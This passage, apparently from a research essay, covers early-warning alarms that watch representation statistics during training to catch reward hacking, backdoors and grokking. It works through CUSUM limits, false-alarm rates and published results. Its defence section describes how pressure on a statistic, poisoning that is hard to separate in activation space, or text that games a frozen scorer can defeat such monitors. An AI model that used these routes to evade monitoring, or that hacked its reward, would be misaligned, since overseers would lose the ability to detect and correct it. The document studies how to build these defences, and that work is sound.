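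### When somebody else controls the data

Poisoning a small share of the data usually changes effective rank very little, so an attacker has little need to hide the change. Methods that rank or cluster individual examples are more sensitive, but attacks designed to make poisoned examples hard to separate from clean ones in activation space have defeated them. A normal reading is therefore weak evidence that data from an untrusted source is clean.

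### Possible defences

Developers could train or select on one statistic and monitor another, but the second has to make different mistakes, which is unlikely if both come from the same spectrum. For example, the tenfold stretch that cut effective rank to 1.07 also cuts the participation ratio from 2.91 to 1.02 and stable rank from 2 to 1.01. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) found some discouraging evidence for monitors that look for particular concepts, as training against some activation probes also made probes held out of training miss more. A test of behaviour, such as a grader without the loophole, is a better second check because reshaping the representations can't improve its result unless the outputs also change.

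Comparing a statistic across several layers could expose a stretch that the next layer undoes, because the reading would change suddenly at one layer but not at its neighbours. This would not help against a penalty like Kazanskii's, which applies to every hidden layer. The other layers also have to carry the signal. When Tang and Yang computed stable rank at early and middle layers, it was mostly little better than chance at identifying the better answer.

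**Secret probe sets.** Keeping the probe inputs secret stops a model from learning to look normal on those inputs alone. It does little against pressure that changes the representations of ordinary inputs in general, because the representations of similar secret inputs would change too. Kazanskii's penalty worked about as well on a fresh random 5% of the training examples at each step (141 of 2,822) as on all of them, so pressure on small samples was evidently enough to affect the whole network.

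One defence, which SR-GRPO already uses, is to measure with a frozen network so that the model in training can't change the network that measures it. But the frozen network receives only the text, so it can't detect an internal change before that change affects the model's answers. The model could also still learn to write text that the frozen network scores too highly.

Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these defences preserves a shape statistic's early warning. Researchers could test this directly by training matched runs with and without a penalty on one statistic, including some runs in which the event never happens. They could then compare the two sets of runs on the lead times and false-alarm rates of that statistic and of several others left out of the penalty.

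## How should an alarm be set, and how many false alarms would it give?

An engineer should settle an alarm's design before looking at the run it will monitor, because each choice left open until afterwards makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for a warning. These choices also largely determine how many false alarms to expect, and the engineer can estimate that number in advance with simple arithmetic.

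### The event, the readings and the baseline

The event needs a fixed behavioural definition, such as "at least half of the sampled answers rewrite the tests". The engineer then fixes the probe set, the layers and the exact formula for the statistic.

Readings have to be frequent enough to leave time for a response. Suppose a statistic starts to change 1,000 steps before the event and the alarm needs ten readings to go off. The alarm would come 1,000 steps after the event if readings were taken every 200 steps, but 500 steps before it if they were taken every 50.

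The baseline should come from healthy runs of the same recipe at the same point in training, because normal values shift with both. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, gives a worked procedure. Kakati trained small image networks without labels on artificial images, and many of them abruptly lost part of what they had learned. That event differs from a new capability, a hack or a backdoor, but it poses the same monitoring problem. The procedure converts each reading into a standard score:

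z = (change in the monitored run − median change in the healthy runs) / usual variation

Suppose effective rank has risen by 0.8 since the last reading, and that it rose by 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 over the same stretch of training in four healthy runs. The median healthy rise is 0.45, so if the usual variation is 0.1, z is (0.8 − 0.45) / 0.1 = 3.5. Kakati computes the usual variation from medians, so one odd healthy run hardly affects it.

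Tracking changes in a statistic rather than its level removes the normal trend but also hides lasting shifts. If effective rank jumps and stays high, only one change is large and the rest look ordinary. Adding up the z values from the start of monitoring recovers the level, and Kakati did this for one of the three alarm rules tested.

A baseline can also be a trained model. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026), a small network learns what undisturbed runs look like and flags departures from that pattern as signs of instability. Its inputs are gradients, losses and optimiser statistics, not representations.

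### The cumulative-sum chart

The simplest rule goes off when one reading is extreme. A limit high enough to ignore noise will miss small shifts, even if they last. The cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations until they become convincing. It keeps one total for upward shifts and one for downward shifts:

S⁺ₜ = max(0, S⁺ₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

S⁻ₜ = max(0, S⁻ₜ₋₁ − zₜ − k)

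Here zₜ is the latest reading's distance from its expected value, in standard deviations. Subtracting the allowance k at every reading keeps ordinary noise from building up. The alarm goes off when either total exceeds a limit h.

With k = 0.5, h = 5 and readings of 0.4, 1.5, 1.2, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6, the upward total goes 0, 1.0, 1.7, 3.2, 4.5, 5.6, so the alarm goes off at the sixth reading. No reading was more than 2 standard deviations from normal, so a rule that checks each reading separately against a limit of 3 standard deviations would have missed the shift. The total was last at zero after the first reading, which suggests the shift began with the second.

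*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains that the best allowance is half the size of the shift one wants to detect, so the common default of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. JMP, a maker of statistical software, calculates that an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5 give an average of 465 readings between false alarms, and the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the same figure.

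According to JMP, a real shift of one standard deviation takes about 10 readings to detect. The shift adds 1 to the total at each reading and the allowance removes 0.5, so the total takes about ten readings to reach 5.

At a rate of one false alarm in 465 readings, a healthy run with 1,000 readings would average about two false alarms, and about 88% of such runs would have at least one. By a standard approximation, reducing that share to 5% requires raising the limit from 5 to about 8.7, and the chart then takes about 18 readings to detect the same shift.

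### Why training curves break these figures

The calculation assumes the readings are independent. But consecutive checkpoints have similar weights, so when one reading is high by chance, the next probably is too.

Ten consecutive readings that add up to more than 10 always set off the chart, because subtracting the allowance of 0.5 from each still leaves a total above 5. The chance of a total above 10 is 0.08% if the readings are independent, 2.5% if each has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and 12% if that correlation is 0.9. Taking readings more often strengthens the correlation, so twice as many readings provide much less than twice the information.

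A small leftover trend also causes false alarms. If a healthy statistic drifts from its baseline by 0.02 standard deviations per reading, the chart goes off after about 47 readings, even without noise.

An engineer can avoid both problems by using complete healthy runs, instead of a table, to set the limit. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) does this for a chart based on topological features. The paper measures how often healthy sequences set off the alarm over a fixed length, and rejects any configuration that gives more false alarms than allowed at every limit. It uses separate data to train the method, set the limit, choose between configurations and evaluate the result.

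This approach needs a fair number of healthy runs to keep false alarms rare. Suppose the limit is the highest total that any of n healthy runs reached. A new healthy run of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so it exceeds the limit with probability 1/(n + 1). That is 20% with four healthy runs, 5% with 19 and 1% with 99. Kakati used four healthy runs for each of two network designs, added a 10% margin to the limit, and states that the procedure does not guarantee any particular false-alarm rate.

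### Many statistics, many chances to be wrong

Each extra layer or statistic adds readings that could set off a false alarm. Thirty layers, four statistics and 1,000 checkpoints make 120,000 readings. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per reading, a healthy run would produce 120 false alarms on average, and a single statistic at a single layer would still produce one. Correlation between readings doesn't change these averages, though it would bunch the alarms together.

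If readings are normally distributed, a false alarm rate of 0.1% corresponds to a limit of about 3.3 standard deviations. Reducing the average from 120 false alarms per run to 0.05 would take a limit of about 5.1 standard deviations. But a handful of healthy runs is too few to check such a low rate, and real readings may not follow a normal distribution that far from the mean.

Treating the whole dashboard as one alarm is more practical. The engineer records the highest total that any statistic reached at any layer in each healthy run, then sets the limit from those maxima. This gives a false-alarm rate per run that already accounts for the number of readings and the correlations between them. However, it also raises the limit for every statistic, so adding uninformative ones makes the alarm less sensitive.

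### Testing the frozen rule

Once the engineer has chosen the limit, nothing about the rule should change before it meets new runs, both with and without the event.

The number of negative runs is usually the limiting factor. Howe set the minimum of five per set after a false-alarm cap based on only one negative run gave a meaningless fit. But five negative runs without an alarm show, with 95% confidence, only that the false-alarm rate is below 45%. Even with the 33 negative runs behind Howe's own rule, the rate could still be about 9%.

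Showing a false-alarm rate below 1% takes about 300 negative runs with no alarms, or about 473 if one run raises an alarm. Kakati's standard runs took three to seven hours each on one graphics card, so 300 of them would take 900 to 2,100 hours. That is feasible for a small network but not for a model that takes weeks to train on a large cluster.

### How many alarms would be real?

When an event is rare, even an accurate alarm gives mostly false alarms. Suppose the model learns to hack its reward in 2 of 200 training runs, and an alarm has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% per run. On average, it will go off in 1.8 of the hacking runs and 9.9 of the 198 clean ones, so only about 15% of its alarms will be real.

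| Runs that hack, out of 200 | Real alarms at a 5% false-alarm rate | Real alarms at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 48% |
| 20 | 67% | 91% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% |

Published tests usually resemble the bottom row, because researchers need many events to study. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, 217 of the 468 test checkpoints were dangerous, and about 98% of the monitor's flags were correct. If only 1% of checkpoints were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, about 33% of its flags would be correct.

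An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the first row of the table, an alarm raises the chance that a run is hacking from 1% to 15%, and no alarm lowers it to about 0.1%. An engineer who has time to examine only a dozen of the 200 runs closely should choose the ones that set off the alarm.

### What should an alarm trigger?

With odds like these, the first response to an alarm should use few resources. For suspected reward hacking, it could be a behavioural evaluation with a grader that lacks the loophole. Suppose this evaluation also catches 90% of hacking runs and wrongly fails 5% of clean ones, and its mistakes are independent of the alarm's. Then about 77% of the runs that set off the alarm and fail the evaluation would be hacking, which is a much better reason to pause training than the alarm alone.

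If the evaluation confirms the problem, the engineer can use the chart to estimate how far to roll back, and restart from a checkpoint saved before the total last rose above zero. The laboratory therefore has to keep checkpoints for at least as long as the alarm takes to react.

For backdoors, an alarm should prompt a search through the data added to training since the total was last zero, using methods that rank individual examples. An evaluation would probably not be enough, because a model with a backdoor can look normal when the trigger is absent.

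Letting an alarm change the training settings automatically is riskier. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) halved the learning rate whenever a grokking alarm went off, in ten runs that would normally generalise. One run then failed to generalise, whereas none failed when they halved the rate at a fixed or random step. The alarm-based schedule also gave no reliable speed-up.

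### How published alarms have performed

**The grokking alarm.** Wang and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. Every two steps, they recorded the probability that the network assigned to the right answer on each of 100 training sums, and summarised these probabilities with 19 percentiles. In each window of training, they fitted a linear rule to predict how the percentiles change. The alarm goes off when the rule's error exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows.

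**The drift alarm.** *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) measures how much a network's representations have changed from those of a reference copy. The method lists the distances between every pair of inputs, once for the current network and once for the reference copy, and defines drift as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two lists. If three distances go from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, the drift is zero because their order hasn't changed.

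The table compares these with Kakati's results. Kakati counted an alarm as timely if it came within ten epochs of the decline, before or after. (An epoch was 500 training steps.)

| Alarm | Study | Events caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN intrinsic dimension, best rule | Kakati | 9 of 26 | 6 or 7 of 13 runs |
| Spectral decay exponent, best rule | Kakati | 9 of 26 | 5 of 13 runs |
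| Term in the training loss, best rule | Kakati | 9 of 26 | 2 of 13 runs |
| Effective rank over chosen groups of images | Kakati | 23 to 25 of 26 | At most 1 of 13 runs |
| Error of the linear rule | Wang and colleagues | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 runs |
| The same rule on other seeds | Wang and colleagues | 0 of 5 | 0 of 11 runs |
| Drift in the order of distances | Raju | 90% | 5% of harmless readings |

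**Label-free geometry did poorly in Kakati's test.** The first three rows also overstate how well it did, because Kakati picked the best combinations of statistic and rule after seeing the results. RankMe did worse, catching at most 6 of the 26 declines. It rose while the networks were losing what they had learned, so an engineer looking for a fall in rank would have mistaken the decline for progress. Kakati tested only three alarm rules and set their limits using runs on a different mix of images, so a better-designed alarm might do better.

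The fourth row came from a mistake. Its statistic, LiDAR, is an effective rank computed over groups of related images. Kakati had meant each group to contain versions of one image, but the images in each group shared only their energy (roughly, overall brightness) and differed in shape. LiDAR therefore mostly tracked how the network represented energy, which was part of what the network was losing. With the intended groups, LiDAR flagged at most one decline under the same rules. Building the groups that worked better requires knowing in advance what the network might lose, so this result is similar to the success of monitors that follow a chosen direction.

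**A score that ranked runs well still gave many false alarms.** Wang and colleagues' score ranked a grokking run above a non-grokking one 93% of the time, but their fixed rule went off in half the runs that didn't generalise. Lowering the limit to five times the baseline in a single window caught all five grokking runs but raised false alarms in 11 of the 12 non-grokking runs. A limit of 20 times the baseline cut the false alarms to 3 of 12 but caught only two of the five grokking runs.

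The median lead was 1,068 steps (95% interval 142 to 2,426) among alarms that came in time. Across all grokking runs in which the alarm went off, the median drops to 574 steps and the interval includes zero.

Some of the false alarms may have been early, because the runs lasted 6,000 steps and some networks trained without weight decay generalise only after more than 500,000. The method also provides little information about representations, because it tracks the network's answers. When Wang and colleagues applied it to hidden states in four grokking runs, it never raised an alarm. They regard this as a limit of the method, which suits single numbers better than long vectors.

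**Raju's false-alarm rate comes from artificially damaged models**, with added noise or random changes to their weights, not from checkpoints of a training run. Raju calls a reading harmless if accuracy on a sentiment test fell by less than 1%. The measure raised false alarms in 7.3% of harmless readings, the same rate as CKA, an older similarity measure. Procrustes distance, which rotates one cloud of points to fit the other and measures the remaining gap, raised them in 44%.

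The reported earlier warning refers to a lower noise level, not an earlier point in training. Raju added increasing amounts of noise to 26 models, and drift passed 5% at a slightly lower noise level than CKA did.

An alarm set at 5% would go off during normal fine-tuning. Raju also compared 23 pairs of related models, nearly all a base model and its instruction-tuned version, and the drift was above 10% in every pair. It was 10.6% even between two Pythia models trained separately on the original and de-duplicated versions of the same data. Even if the 7.3% false-alarm rate did carry over to training, a healthy run with 1,000 readings would average 73 false alarms.

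**An alarm for pretraining.** *From Anisotropy to Anomaly* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with the technology company Huawei, describes the only one of these systems aimed at pretraining language models. The system combines a measure of statistical correlation with anisotropy, the tendency of representations to point in similar directions. The paper's summary reports early-warning signals on a small GPT-style model, an image transformer and Pythia-2.8B, but gives no lead times or false-alarm rates. The collaboration shows industrial interest in such monitors, though not that a laboratory relies on one.

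### The simpler signals to beat

Training software already records several warning signs that take little compute to measure. For reinforcement learning, *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) recommends tracking the reward, the length of the answers, the model's divergence from its starting point, and how often the algorithm cuts back an update that is too large. The thresholds are rules of thumb, such as investigating a change of more than 30% in average answer length. According to von Csefalvay, changes in length often come hundreds of steps before more obvious failures.

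These signals also give false alarms and miss problems. In the test of TRACE with disguised answers, answer length and divergence changed in much the same way whether or not the model was hacking. But these signals take almost no computation, so a geometry alarm is worth adding only if it catches more events, or catches them earlier, at the same false-alarm rate. The grokking study shows why this comparison matters. Across 22 runs, the overall size of the weights separated grokking from non-grokking runs almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98), but it gave no timely alarms when Wang and colleagues set its limit in the same way as the other signal's.

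### Negative runs for a model trained only once

A laboratory that trains its largest model once has no healthy copy of that run for comparison, though several partial substitutes exist. A thousand uneventful checkpoints from one run still count as only one healthy run. If that run sets off no alarm, the laboratory can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 95% of healthy runs would set one off.

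*The run's own past* can show how noisy the statistic is, but the event may already have begun during the period used for calibration. Kakati's first procedure calibrated each run on its own epochs 30 to 60. Seven of the 26 scored declines began in that window, so the procedure treated part of each of those declines as normal.

*Smaller runs of the same recipe* cost little enough to repeat. Twenty without a false alarm would put the false-alarm rate for such runs below 14%. But a limit that works for them may not work for a larger model. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the error of the linear rule peaked at about 0.24 in the smallest transformers and 0.84 in the largest, under the same weight decay. A laboratory could set the limit at one size and test it at the next size up before trusting it on the largest model. Some of the small runs should also be blocked runs, in which the event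 can't happen, as Howe recommends.

*Short branches from a saved checkpoint* come closest to the real run. In reinforcement learning, a laboratory could resume training from the checkpoint several times, using different random seeds and keeping the tests locked, to see how the statistic moves when hacking is impossible. Reinforcement learning is usually much shorter than pretraining, so a few branches may be feasible. But the branches share most of their history, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate runs.

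*Artificial changes* can test an alarm's sensitivity when no real event is available. Kakati added noise to the representations of 21 runs that hadn't declined. In 12 to 14 of them, noise along the direction that encodes energy set off the accidental LiDAR alarm in time, while noise along the direction for shape never did. A test like this can show that an alarm misses a known change, but it can't show that a real hack or new capability would change the representations in the same way.
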